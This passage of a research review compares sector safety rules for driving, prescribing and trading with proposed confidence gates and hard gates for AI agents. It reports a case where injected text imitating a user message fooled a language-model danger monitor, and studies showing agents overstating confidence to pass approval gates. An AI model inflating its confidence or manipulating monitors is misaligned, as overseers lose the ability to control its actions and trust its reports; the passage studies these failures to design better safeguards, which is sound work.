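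Suppose an AI recommends putting 60% of a fund into shares and the reference method recommends 40%. If α is 0.25, the fund puts in 45%. The policy uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about hidden conditions, such as whether the market is calm or in crisis. It then chooses α to maximise long-run value, with penalties for risk, for departing from the reference and for what Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

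Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + recent change in beliefs) × expected loss.

Dixon reports that changing the AI's stated confidence had no effect on its authority, α. The experiment's setup guaranteed this result, because Dixon held the beliefs, recommendations and Belief-at-Risk fixed, and stated confidence does not appear in the quantity that the policy maximises. Dixon proves this as a theorem, and acknowledges that confidence can affect authority if it changes the other inputs.

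Overconfidence can enter through those inputs, because the AI also supplies probabilities for the hidden conditions, which the policy uses to update its beliefs. Suppose the policy initially assigns equal probability to calm and crisis, and a crisis would cost 10 units while calm would cost nothing. If the AI gives calm a probability of 90%, Belief-at-Risk is about 0.64. If it gives 99%, Belief-at-Risk falls to about 0.013, which favours a higher α. An overconfident AI could therefore gain authority even though the policy ignores its stated confidence. The policy also tracks past reliability, which might correct the problem, but only after some errors.

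In Dixon's simulations, a fund that followed an AI without restriction lost an average of 2.5% a year when the AI became unreliable, while a restricted fund gained 5.6%. When the AI was consistently good, the restriction reduced the average annual return from 8.9% to 6.1%. In a separate comparison, Dixon's policy ranked above a simple confidence threshold overall, but the two had the same average rank for risk-adjusted returns. The policy's advantage came from a governance score that penalises giving the AI authority in risky conditions, which is close to the policy's own objective.

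Blending an AI's decision with a reference method's suits a portfolio better than a car or a prescription. If the AI would steer left around an obstacle and the reference method would steer right, averaging the two would send the car straight into it. Dixon's proof that a blended decision is always permissible assumes that any mixture of two permissible decisions is also permissible, which is false in this case.

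### The reply from supporters of confidence gates

The objection that fixed rules catch only anticipated problems also applies to safety monitors and hard gates. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that safety filters for driving mainly prevent collisions and other immediate dangers, not decisions that make the journey impossible to complete. A car could pass every such check while taking a route that leaves it without enough charge to reach a hospital. More testing beforehand would not reveal every problem either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which recommends Simplex as a runtime safeguard, states that no amount of design-time evidence can guarantee that a system will encounter only anticipated behaviour.

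A medication order for a patient with an unfamiliar combination of illnesses could also pass all six gates if the policy does not require review for that drug. Low confidence would then be the only warning. Zabolotnii's approach can handle this case because it allows low confidence to trigger a review or count as a failed gate. Supporters of hard gates and supporters of confidence gates therefore have no reason to discard either confidence estimates or checks on the medication list.

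Gates can also block useful actions, and each additional gate increases that risk. If six gates each wrongly block 2% of useful actions, and their mistakes are independent, together they block about 11%. Zabolotnii acknowledges that blocking by default can cause harm through delayed care or denied services, and the tests did not measure that harm in practice.

The two sides disagree most clearly about whether high confidence should let an agent skip a human review. Suppose a wrong prescription does 1,000 units of harm, a review does 1 unit by causing delay, and the reviewer catches every error. If the software is wrong in one of every 2,000 high-confidence cases, a review prevents 0.5 units of harm on average and causes 1, so patients would be better off without it. But if the software is actually wrong in one of every 100 such cases, a review prevents 10 units on average, and skipping it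 would be a serious mistake.

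## How the sector rules and the agent-level proposals compare

Hard gates closely resemble the pre-trade controls that trading firms already use, but a confidence gate has no close counterpart in the rules of any of the three sectors. The table compares these two proposals with one set of rules from each sector. The driving column covers Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 (available on EUR-Lex), which already applies to fully automated vehicles, whereas UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Unless an entry names another rule, the medical column covers the US special controls for insulin controllers, and the trading column covers the EU regulation on algorithmic trading. The last two columns cover the confidence gate that LaRocco and colleagues propose for prescribing and the gates in Zabolotnii's contract. L marks binding law, V a voluntary standard and P a proposal.

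| | Driving | Medicine | Trading | Confidence gate | Hard gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a restriction | L: Leaving the operational design domain, or a failure that prevents driving | L: Lost contact with the sensor or pump, or data outside set limits | L: An order or total beyond a preset limit | P: Confidence below a threshold | P: A mandatory check that fails or returns "unknown" |
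| Who measures it | L: The driving system | L: The controller and the devices connected to it | L: Automatic checks that the program cannot override | P: The agent | P: Checks separate from the agent |
| Who sets the limit | L: The manufacturer, subject to approval | L: The manufacturer, subject to FDA review | L: The firm | P: Undecided | P: An accountable owner, using a risk analysis |
| What must happen next | L: A stop in the safest possible place | L: Treatment stays safe; the manufacturer chooses how | L: The check blocks the order | P: A clinician takes the case | P: The agent retries, switches component, escalates, defers or stops |
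| Evidence needed before use | L: Tests and a demonstration that the risk is not unreasonable; V: a UL 4600 safety case | L: Clinical data | L: Tests away from the live market, then a designated person's authorisation | P: Calibration on past cases | P: A component suited to the task; no trials specified |
| What the system or firm records | L: 17 kinds of event, with time, place and software version | L: Commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections | L: The algorithm and the trader or client behind each order | P: Confidence and the reasoning behind each decision | P: Every step, gate result, version and reviewer |
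| Who answers for harm | L: The manufacturer for compliance; courts decide compensation | L: The manufacturer for compliance; courts decide compensation | L: The firm; in the US, its chief executive certifies the controls | P: The clinician or developer, depending on the kind of uncertainty | P: A named role; no rule on compensation |

The sectors, like the two proposals, differ on whether to trust the system's own measurements. A trading program has no part in checking its orders, but a driving system must itself detect when it is leaving its operational design domain. A faulty camera could therefore hide both a pedestrian and the fog that should have stopped the car.

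### Approved limits and the agent's confidence

Whether either approach can stop an action depends on whether the action is within approved limits and whether the agent is sure of it.

| | Agent unsure | Agent confident |
|---|---|---|
| Action outside approved limits | The limits and the confidence gate both stop it | Only the limits stop it |
| Action inside approved limits | Only the confidence gate stops it | Neither stops it, even if it is wrong |

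A car that enters fog its manufacturer has excluded must stop, even if it is 99% confident that the road is empty. In clear weather on an approved road, a confidence gate could make the car slow down because it is unsure about a single object. Most of a good agent's actions are confident and within its operating limits, and most of those are correct. Neither the limits nor the confidence gate catches the ones that are wrong, and a hard gate catches them only if someone has written a check for that particular problem.

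Using both approaches helps only if they catch different errors. Suppose an agent would make 100 harmful errors a year. The limits alone would stop 70 of them, and a confidence gate alone would stop 60. If the two work independently, the gate stops 60% of the 30 errors that the limits miss, and 12 escape. If both catch the same obvious problems, such as missing data, as many as 30 can escape and the gate adds nothing. A developer therefore needs to test the gate on errors that the existing limits miss.

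Attackers can sometimes make a dangerous action look safe. Zabolotnii cites a research system in which a language model scored the danger of each action out of 10, and any score of 3 or more halted the action until a person decided. Testers added text that imitated a message from the user. The average score for a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score was below 3. The same text could not have changed a fixed limit, such as a maximum payment size.

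Limits can also reduce the harm from confident errors without detecting them. A maximum order size limits the loss from a bad trade, and a maximum insulin dose limits an overdose. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets a maximum speed of 30 km/h for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. For other driverless vehicles, the EU still allows no more than 1,500 registrations of each type a year, which limits how many vehicles can share the same flaw.

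### A partly hidden pedestrian

Suppose a fully automated car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a parked van when its camera captures part of a person's shoulder behind the van. The system estimates an 8% chance that someone is about to step out.

The EU's 2022 regulation already covers this situation in general terms. It requires "anticipatory behaviour" to reduce the risk when a critical situation could become imminent, including when pedestrians are partly or fully hidden. It doesn't specify how likely it must be that a pedestrian is there before the car slows down, or how much the car must slow. The European Commission is more specific about valet parking. The car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles crossing its path, and the tests include hidden moving objects and a small object placed just behind a curve. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

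A confidence gate would set a definite threshold for slowing down. If hitting the pedestrian does 1,000 units of harm, and slowing down does 1 unit and prevents the collision, the car should slow down whenever the chance of someone stepping out exceeds 0.1%. An 8% chance is well above that threshold. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only 10 from 30 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the slower car stops with 5 metres to spare, while the faster one hits them at about 35 km/h.

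The gate would not help if the system mistook the pedestrian's shoulder for part of the van and calculated a 99.99% probability that nobody was there. It also might not help if the van hid the pedestrian completely, because a system that estimates confidence only for visible objects would produce no estimate for the pedestrian. A fixed rule to slow down beside any vehicle large enough to hide a person would cover both cases, but it would slow journeys on every street with parked vans.

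The regulation requires the car to record the start of emergency braking and the collision, but not the system's earlier estimate that someone might step out. After a crash, investigators could therefore face the same difficulty as in Tempe.

### A prescription renewal with an incomplete record

A patient asks a prescribing service to renew the statin simvastatin. Last week a hospital prescribed her the antibiotic clarithromycin. Taking the two together can cause severe muscle damage, but the service's record does not include the antibiotic.

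US rules don't make clear what the software should do. The FDA recommends that decision-support software flag missing data to the clinician, but here no clinician makes the decision. Escalating uncertain cases, as in Utah's pilot, would help only if the software detected that data were missing.

If the record mentions the hospital stay but the hospital has not yet sent its summary, either proposal could stop the renewal. With a confidence gate, the missing summary should lower the software's confidence, and the clinician would learn that the problem was missing knowledge. With hard gates, the check for complete records would fail however confident the software was.

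The hard gate is more dependable here, but it would stop many harmless renewals. Suppose 2,000 of a service's 10,000 daily requests have a gap in the record, and the gap matters in 50 of them. Clinicians would have to review 40 requests for each one where the gap matters. A good confidence score could reduce that number by letting the software renew a drug when the gap doesn't matter.

If nothing in the record mentions the hospital, the record looks complete. The software's confidence could then be high, and all six of Zabolotnii's gates could pass. The service would need information from elsewhere, such as pharmacy records, or it could ask the patient whether she has started any new medicines.

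### A price feed that disagrees with others

Suppose a trading program uses a price feed that shows a share at $52, while two other feeds show it at $50. The program repeatedly orders 8,000 shares at $50.05 because that is below the price in its feed.

Each order is worth about $400,000 and stays within the limits in the earlier trading example. The EU and US rules do not appear to require the program to compare its feeds. If the program starts with no open positions, it can buy 12 times before the $5 million capital limit blocks the next order. The firm would pay roughly the market price, so it might not lose much, but it would hold about $4.8 million of shares it had no good reason to buy.

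The limits are less reliable if they use the same faulty feed. A 3% limit blocks purchases above $51.50 when the reference price is $50, but allows them up to $53.56 when it uses the faulty price of $52.

A confidence gate could stop the first order, but only if the program uses the disagreement between feeds in its estimate. Suppose each feed is wrong one time in a thousand, independently of the others. The $52 price is right only if both other feeds are wrong, so the odds against it are at least about 1,000 to 1. But if the other two feeds come from one supplier and always fail together, the odds are even. A program that treated them as independent would be far too confident about which price was right.

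A feed that differs from the others may be right, because the fastest feed shows a price change before the others do. A gate that stopped trading at every disagreement would therefore block trades based on the latest price. The firm could ignore brief differences and stop the program only if they persist. Zabolotnii's context gate would need a similar addition, because it requires information to be fresh and traceable, and a wrong price can meet both requirements.

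### What the rules and proposals have in common, and what the proposals lack

A few products and rules already work somewhat like a confidence gate. For example, IDx-DR rejects poor-quality photographs, and the US rule on insulin controllers covers out-of-range data. Both checks apply to the input rather than to the system's confidence in its answer.

The EU's driving rules go slightly further. The 2022 regulation requires the system to "evaluate its ability to fulfil" the entire driving task. This could cover doubt about what the camera shows, but the requirement appears among the provisions on faults and failures, so a manufacturer might satisfy it with checks on the sensors and brakes. Under the European Commission's valet parking rules, if a temporary location error makes the car appear to have left its approved area, the car may continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside.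 The rules set no time limit for this confirmation.

The agent-level proposals are weakest on evidence. IDx-DR was tested in a clinical trial, while the evidence for the two proposals comes from a survey and artificial coding tasks. Zabolotnii outlines the study that would be needed. Two qualified reviewers would label consequential actions from a particular field, then researchers would introduce one fault into a copy of each case. They would compare the contract with another system with the same detectors, and count harmful actions, wrong refusals and delays.

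The proposals also do not require a safety case for the whole system, though a gate could form part of one. For example, a developer might claim that its software refers at least 95% of dangerous renewals to a clinician, and support the claim with results from recent patients. The developer would still have to show that clinicians correct those renewals and that any the software misses pose an acceptable risk.

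Sector rules are also clearer about responsibility than the agent-level proposals. Under the valet parking rules, the manufacturer remains solely responsible for compliance even when another company operates the system, and the operating manual must designate the people responsible for safe operation. Zabolotnii comes close by requiring a named accountable role and an owner for the fallback. LaRocco and colleagues would assign responsibility partly according to the kind of uncertainty in each case, so an injured patient might not know whom to hold responsible until someone examined the record.

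### Published attempts to map agent safeguards onto standards

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the broadest comparisons. It divides an agent's work into ten stages, from perception to logging, and considers five qualities at each stage, including safety and accountability. It connects these qualities to ISO 21448, the EU AI Act and IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems that grades safety functions by how reliable they must be.

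The researchers then rated nine types of agent design. Four received a low rating for safety, two low to medium, two medium and one high. The design with the high rating separates the agent's reasoning from its permission to act, as hard gates do. This favours Zabolotnii's approach, but the ratings are the researchers' judgements, not test results. The applications covered in detail in the survey include vehicles and power grids but not medicine or trading.

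*AgentStripes* (2026) assesses agents by the evidence for their safeguards. It lists checks such as an emergency stop and control of consequential actions as only partial matches for two international standards on software quality. It marks ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, as "not applicable" because evidence about software cannot show that an organisation conforms. The same problem applies to sector rules, since even a perfect gate would not show that a broker tests its controls or that a car maker investigates crashes.

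Other comparisons mainly identify gaps. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) points out that aviation, medical devices and cars have long had standards for checking software before use, but business agents have no equivalent. It adds that current AI frameworks specify what to verify but not how. For systems that do some of their computing on remote servers, *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that nobody has yet worked out how to match fallbacks and audit records to established safety levels, or how to certify the transfer of control between the servers and the machine. In cybersecurity, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) found three overlapping sets of standards for AI, with no published mapping between them or to the EU AI Act.

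No published work appears to map agent safeguards to the FDA's special controls or the SEC's market access rule. A developer who wanted to rely on a confidence gate in either sector would have to explain to the regulator which requirements the gate met.

### The two factual questions

Whether to add a confidence gate to existing limits depends on how many errors it prevents and how much harm it does by stopping correct actions. Under Chow's rule, stopping a group of actions is worthwhile if the share of them that would have been wrong exceeds the harm from one stop divided by the harm from one error.

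In the earlier example, 60 (12%) of the 500 renewals about which the software was least confident were wrong. Stopping all 500 is worthwhile if each stop does less than 12% as much harm as an error. If confidence were unrelated to errors, only about 1% of the stopped renewals would be wrong, and that threshold would fall to about 1%.

The choice therefore depends on whether an agent's confidence falls when it is about to make a mistake, even in unfamiliar conditions. It also depends on how much harm results when a car stops, a patient waits or a hurried clinician has to decide instead.

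## Whether confidence estimates can be relied on when it matters

An agent's confidence can stay high before a mistake for several reasons. Sometimes its confidence score is only weakly related to whether it is right, especially after conditions change. Training can also reward an agent for overstating its confidence. And in a system with several components, one may have low confidence in its conclusion but pass it on without indicating that. Most of the recent experiments on these problems used film ratings, quiz questions or simulated household chores. One used hospital records, and none involved a car or a trading program.

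### When a stricter threshold lowers accuracy

Raising the confidence threshold, which is meant to limit an agent to safer cases, can leave it with riskier ones. Suppose an agent is right in 90 of the 100 cases where its confidence is between 0.8 and 0.9, but in only 85 of the 100 where its confidence is above 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, it acts on all 200 cases and is right 87.5% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the more accurate half, and accuracy falls to 85%.

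Doku's Confidence Gate Theorem states when this cannot happen. Raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if, for every pair of confidence levels a < b,

accuracy of cases with confidence from a up to b ≤ accuracy of cases with confidence of b or more.

This follows because accuracy at threshold a is a weighted average of the two sides of the inequality. Moving the threshold up to b removes the lower band, which increases accuracy if that band was less accurate than the rest and decreases it if the band was more accurate.

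The condition depends on the order of the scores, not their calibration. A system that reports 0.99 when it is right 70% of the time, and 0.6 when it is right 50% of the time, is badly calibrated but satisfies the condition. Its developer could still find a useful threshold by experiment. The theorem also does not establish how much accuracy improves. An agent could decline half its cases and raise its accuracy only from 87.5% to 87.6%, which would rarely be worthwhile under Chow's rule.

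Doku acknowledges that the condition is simple but argues that it is valuable because it is easy to check. A developer sorts past cases into confidence bands and looks for a band with better results than the cases with higher confidence. Doku found one in advertising data, where a hand-made score was meant to predict which visitors would buy something. Visitors with the lowest scores bought more often (9.3%) than those with middling scores (6.9%). A statistical model fitted to the same data ranked the groups correctly.

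### Missing data and changing conditions

Doku argues that whether a confidence estimate can be relied on depends on why the agent is uncertain. Sometimes the agent has too little data about a case, such as a new customer, and a score based on the amount of data will be low, as it should be. At other times the agent has plenty of data, but it is out of date because the world has changed.

Doku compared the two situations using a program that predicts how people will rate films. One test used new users, and the other had the program predict later ratings from earlier ones. The program's confidence depended on how many past ratings it had for the film, or for the film and the user. The table shows the typical error in stars (the root-mean-square error) after withholding the least confident predictions. The last column instead bases confidence on how closely five versions of the program agree.

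| Predictions withheld | New users, data count | Later ratings, data count | Later ratings, agreement of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

When predictions were withheld using a confidence score based on the number of ratings, the error for new users fell each time more were withheld. For later ratings, withholding a quarter of the predictions left a larger error than withholding none. A person who has rated hundreds of films may have changed their tastes, which the count doesn't show. As the threshold rose, the error increased as often with this score as it did when predictions were withheld at random. Agreement between models was a much better measure of confidence, and the error increased only once, by a small amount.

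Adjusting the thresholds as new data arrive cannot correct a confidence score that puts cases in the wrong order. When Doku tried this on four successive blocks of 5,000 ratings, the average error was slightly larger than with fixed thresholds, 1.032 against 1.028. Almost all of that difference came from the first block, where there were no earlier results to adjust to. The two methods performed almost identically in the other three blocks, so recalibration neither helped nor clearly did harm.

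Training a second model to recognise the first one's mistakes also worked less well when the data changed. Doku trained a classifier to identify the film program's largest errors. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.71 on the training data and between 0.61 and 0.62 on new data. Errors of that size were also roughly three times as common on the new data, rising from 5% of predictions to between 14% and 16%.

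The differences in the film experiment are only hundredths of a star, and Doku concedes that the evidence on changing conditions comes mainly from this one dataset. But older research supports the same conclusion. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues compared many methods of estimating uncertainty and found that some which looked sound on familiar data failed badly on changed data. Combining several models was among the more robust approaches.

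The same mechanism could plausibly make count-based scores in driving and trading most misleading where the agent seems to have the most experience. A driving system may have the most data on a junction in its home city, and its score there would stay high the day after the council reversed a lane. A trading program may have years of prices for a heavily traded share, but those prices could be a poor guide on the day a central bank unexpectedly changes its policy.

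### Sorting hospital patients

Doku's clinical test is more encouraging. It used records of 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a US research database. The software assigned each patient to one of 12 care pathways, as an insurer might when deciding whether to authorise treatment.

| Confidence threshold | Share of patients assigned automatically | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
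| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rose with every increase in the confidence threshold, and confidence differed from actual accuracy by only about three percentage points on average. Although the software was usually wrong, a high confidence score was a reliable sign that it was likely to be right.

At the strictest threshold, the software would have handled only about 90 of the 10,000 patients. It made roughly one mistake among them, which is consistent with a true error rate of 5%, so the figure of 98.6% is not strong evidence that the software could safely act alone. The records also came from one database, MIMIC-IV. Doku warns that the thresholds may not transfer to another database, and found that a set of synthetic Medicare claims had a very different mix of pathways.

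### Agents that take many steps

An agent's confidence can also become less reliable during a task. Lin and colleagues asked language-model agents at every step to estimate their probability of eventually succeeding. Two agents answered questions that required several searches, with a limit of six steps. Two others did chores in a simulated house, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere, with a limit of 50 steps. The last two columns show the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

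| Model and task | Runs | Success rate | Gap early in the task | Gap late in the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 300 | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 300 | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, chores | 512 | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chores | 416 | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were overconfident late in the task, although the figure for Gemini rests on only 13 late estimates. Successful runs tend to finish early, so those still going near the step limit have mostly gone wrong, but the agents did not lower their estimates nearly enough as the steps ran out. In the simulated house, the easiest type of chore took about 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time.

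The number of steps in a run was often more informative than the agent's stated confidence. Lin and colleagues measured how well each method separated runs that would succeed from runs that would fail, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For the chores, the step count scored 0.755 with Qwen and 0.768 with Llama. Qwen's stated confidence scored 0.533. Llama's scored 0.293, so its confidence tended to be higher in the runs that failed, and a gate based on it would have done worse than chance. For the questions, however, Gemini's stated confidence beat the step count, and there was no clear winner for the larger Qwen model.

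Recalibration reduced the average error but did not solve the problem. For the questions that Qwen answered, it cut the overall calibration error from 12.5 percentage points to 2.8 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. For Llama, it reduced the error to almost zero by replacing nearly every estimate with the average success rate across all the steps, 11%, which does not help decide which runs to stop. Lin and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied the amount of recalibration data. As few as 25 runs with known outcomes usually improved calibration on the questions, but even 200 did not make the scores better at identifying failures.

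The agents' confidence in individual actions was no better as a warning. In the chores where an agent made a mistake, Qwen made its first about a third of the way through and Llama about a fifth. Their average confidence in that action was 86% and 84%, respectively. The agents often recovered from the mistake, but they completed the task in at most 10% of these runs because too few steps remained. Over all the steps, confidence in individual actions was too low on average, while forecasts of final success were far too high. A developer therefore cannot judge the accuracy of one score by checking the other.

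Multiplying the step-by-step success rates does not give a reliable figure for the whole task either. For Qwen's first 20 steps, the product of the rates was 49%, but 62% of runs were free of mistakes. Mistakes tended to occur together in the same runs, and multiplying the rates is only valid if mistakes are independent.

Lin and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the models and tasks they tested. Three of the four models are small, and the team tested Gemini only on short tasks. But all four models were overconfident late in their tasks, which is a good reason to check how a prescribing agent's confidence changes between reading the record and sending the prescription.

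### When overstating confidence pays

The experiments so far assume that the agent's score is an honest attempt at an estimate. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, examine what happens when an agent benefits from getting past the gate. They model the agent's payoff as

payoff = w_C × S(r, p) + w_A × q(r) × R.

p is the true probability that the action will succeed, and r is the confidence the agent reports. S scores the accuracy of the report, q is the chance that the gate approves the action, and R is the reward for carrying it out. The weights w_C and w_A set the importance of calibration and autonomy. A common choice for S is the negative squared difference between r and p, known as the Brier score.

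Suppose the true probability is 0.7, the gate requires 0.8 and R is 1. If the agent reports 0.7, the gate blocks the action and the agent gains nothing. If it reports 0.8, it loses 0.1² = 0.01 times the calibration weight and gains the whole autonomy weight. The agent therefore gains more than it loses by overstating whenever the autonomy weight is more than a hundredth of the calibration weight. If the true probability were 0.3, reporting 0.8 would lose it 0.25 times the calibration weight, so the incentive to overstate is strongest just below the threshold.

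An agent can inflate its reports without intending to deceive anyone. Training adjusts a model towards whatever gets a higher reward, and here a slightly inflated report gets a higher reward than an accurate one.

The trilemma is a broader result. If the most useful action sometimes has a true probability below the threshold, no agent can always choose the most useful action, always report its true confidence and always act without approval, because an honest report of 0.7 fails a gate set at 0.8. The incentive to inflate confidence is a more serious finding. The trilemma isn't alarming by itself, since a gate is supposed to block some actions, and an agent that accepts this can remain both useful and honest.

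A gate can sometimes let the right actions through even when agents overstate their confidence. Suppose its designer wants to allow only actions with a true probability of at least 0.8, and being allowed to act is worth 0.01 times the calibration weight to the agent. According to Lovén and colleagues, the designer should set the threshold at 0.9. An agent whose true probability is 0.8 can then overstate by 0.1 and pass, because the penalty is no larger than the gain. An agent at 0.7 would have to overstate by 0.2, and the penalty of 0.04 times the calibration weight would exceed the gain.

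This solution requires the designer to know how much the agent gains from acting, and the gain must be the same for every task. If the gain exceeds 0.04 times the calibration weight, no threshold can block every action with less than a 0.8 chance of success, because the agent can gain by reporting a confidence of 1 for some of them. The records would also mislead investigators, who would see a confidence of 0.9 for an action that had only a 0.8 chance of success.

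Small overstatements of confidence are hard to detect. By the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 cases are enough to detect an overstatement of 0.1 with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss. Detecting an overstatement of 0.01 takes about 60,000 cases.

### The 540-configuration experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions by selecting among a model's answers instead of training it. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 100 arithmetic, factual and programming tasks, up to 32 times each. Its confidence in an answer was the geometric mean of the probabilities it had assigned to the words. A selection rule kept the answer with the highest payoff. They tested 540 configurations, combining six sample sizes, six weights for autonomy, three thresholds and five random seeds.

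Choosing from 32 answers with a rule that rewarded only calibration halved the calibration error compared with taking a single answer. When the rule also rewarded passing the confidence gate, with four times the weight of calibration, the error was 41% higher than without that reward. The selected scores also clustered just above the gate's threshold. With the threshold at 0.7, Lovén and colleagues examined tasks on which the model's true success rate was below 0.7 and found that about 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% of single answers. The pattern was the same for two other models.

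These results show how strongly a reward for passing a confidence threshold can distort confidence, but they are weaker evidence that this happens in practice. The selection rule favoured answers above the threshold, so some clustering there was almost inevitable. The rule also had access to the correct answers, which a deployed system would not have. The experiment did not train a model to see whether it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

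### Remedies, and which systems are at risk

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which give up some autonomy. In one, the agent is bound in advance to hand over to a competent person or system any task that is outside an agreed list or on which its true confidence falls below the threshold. This commitment has to be enforced, because the agent would still gain by breaking it.

The other remedy is to have a second model, the critic, estimate the probability of success. The critic is rewarded only for accuracy, not for approving actions, so training does not push its estimates upward. Like hard gates, this takes the assessment away from the agent, but the critic needs as much information about the case as the agent has. If it makes small errors near the threshold, some actions that should have been blocked will go ahead.

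Lovén and colleagues mention coding agents, medical AI and automated vehicles as examples of the problem, but they do not test a named commercial product. Their assumptions apply to a system only if it reports its confidence, a gate uses the report, and training or selection rewards both accurate reports and acting alone. The assumptions do not cover an insulin controller that follows dose limits without reporting confidence, or Knight Capital's router. They also do not cover ordinary training on human preferences, which does not reward calibration. Such training can still produce overconfident models, since people tend to prefer confident-sounding answers.

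Prescribing software could easily meet the assumptions, because its developer has good reason to reward accurate confidence and every referral to a clinician costs money. Whether Doctronic's software in Utah is at risk depends on how the company trained it and chose the version it released. A company that doesn't reward autonomy in training still applies a similar selection rule if it tests 30 versions and keeps one with good calibration scores and few referrals.

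### Doubt that disappears between components

A well-calibrated confidence estimate is no use if it never reaches the part of the system that makes the decision. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. One component makes a doubtful choice and passes on only the result, such as a search query, a database entry or an instruction to another program. That result can be the same whether there was a clear preference or a near-tie between two options. Because it is complete and correctly formatted, the next component treats it as reliable.

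Suppose one component of a prescribing system reads a blurred hospital letter, assigns a 55% probability to a dose of 5 mg and 45% to 50 mg, and enters 5 mg in the record. A second component assigns a 99% probability that 5 mg is suitable for a patient with that record. If the first component's estimate is right, the chance that the whole decision is correct is only about 54% (0.55 × 0.99). A gate that requires 98% confidence from the second component would let the prescription through.

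Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where the part that planned the car's movements received a definite predicted path with no indication of how uncertain the prediction was.

Shi and colleagues report that several language models were less overconfident about another component's output when they received a signal of its uncertainty. In a separate test, they had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer each question several times and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The model's internal activity predicted this variation better than its answer, a single confidence score or a written description of its uncertainty did. They therefore suggest passing some of this internal information to the next component.

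The test measured only whether the answers varied, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as certain. Passing on internal information also requires access to the inside of the model, which companies that rent one from a supplier may not have. Even with access, people cannot easily read that information.

Shi and colleagues accept that simpler signals are often enough. In the example, the first component could pass on both doses with their probabilities, or a set of plausible answers from conformal prediction. The second component would then have a reason to query the hospital. A clinician or an accident investigator could also read this record, so it suits medicine better than a list of internal values, even if it omits some information.

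### Testing a particular system

Confidence estimates can work well when developers fit them to known outcomes and use them in similar conditions, as with the hospital records. For agents that take many steps, the most promising method may be Holistic Trajectory Calibration (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a simple model to predict success from features of the whole run rather than relying on the agent's stated confidence. Lin and colleagues, who did not test the method themselves, report that its estimates were well calibrated and separated success from failure on eight benchmarks, and that it transferred to unfamiliar kinds of task.

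Such results show that a useful confidence score is possible, but they don't show that a given car or prescribing service has one. To test that, the developer would have to freeze the software and its confidence threshold, then run it on new cases while people make all the real decisions. Independent reviewers would establish the right answer in every case, including those where the software's confidence fell below the threshold. The cases should be more recent than the training data and include conditions likely to cause trouble, such as a new hospital, heavy rain or a day of panic selling.

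The developer also needs to break the results down by condition, because the error rate can be acceptable overall but too high in one condition, as with the pedestrian detector at night. Suppose a prescribing system would have approved 9,500 renewals, of which 38 (0.4%) were wrong, and the target was at most 0.5%. If 20 of those errors were among 500 renewals from a clinic that had just joined the service, the error rate was 4% there and 0.2% elsewhere, so the gate would not be acceptable at the new clinic.

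The developer should also check, as Doku recommends, whether predictions in any confidence band are more accurate than those made with higher confidence. For an agent that takes several steps, Lin and colleagues would compare early and late confidence separately with actual success, and check whether the confidence score predicts failure better than the number of steps does. A cluster of scores just above the threshold would be a reason to suspect inflation, and the developer could see it before the outcomes were known.

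Verifying that a system meets a strict error target takes many cases. Even if the system makes no mistakes, it takes about 600 approved cases to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.5%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Each important condition needs its own sample. A prescribing service that handles thousands of renewals a day could collect enough cases fairly quickly if it could pay for the reviews. A driving developer would find it much harder to collect 3,000 real encounters with people stepping out from behind parked vans, and would have to rely partly on simulations and test tracks. A trading firm has plenty of ordinary days to test on but very few market crashes.

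Testing has to continue after launch. Besides the renewals it refers to clinicians, the service needs to send them a random sample of those with high confidence estimates, because mistakes among these could otherwise go unnoticed until they hurt someone.

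## Whether stopping or asking a human is safer than acting

Even a reliable confidence estimate prevents harm only if the agent has something better to do than act. Chow's rule represents the harm from abstaining as a single number, and the examples so far have assumed a value for it. In practice, that harm depends on what surrounds the car, how long a reviewer takes to answer and how many other agents are stopping at the same time. In San Francisco, a Cruise car badly injured a woman by moving when it should have stayed still. Two years later, Waymo cars added to a traffic jam partly because they were waiting for people to confirm what they should do.

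### The Cruise collision of October 2023

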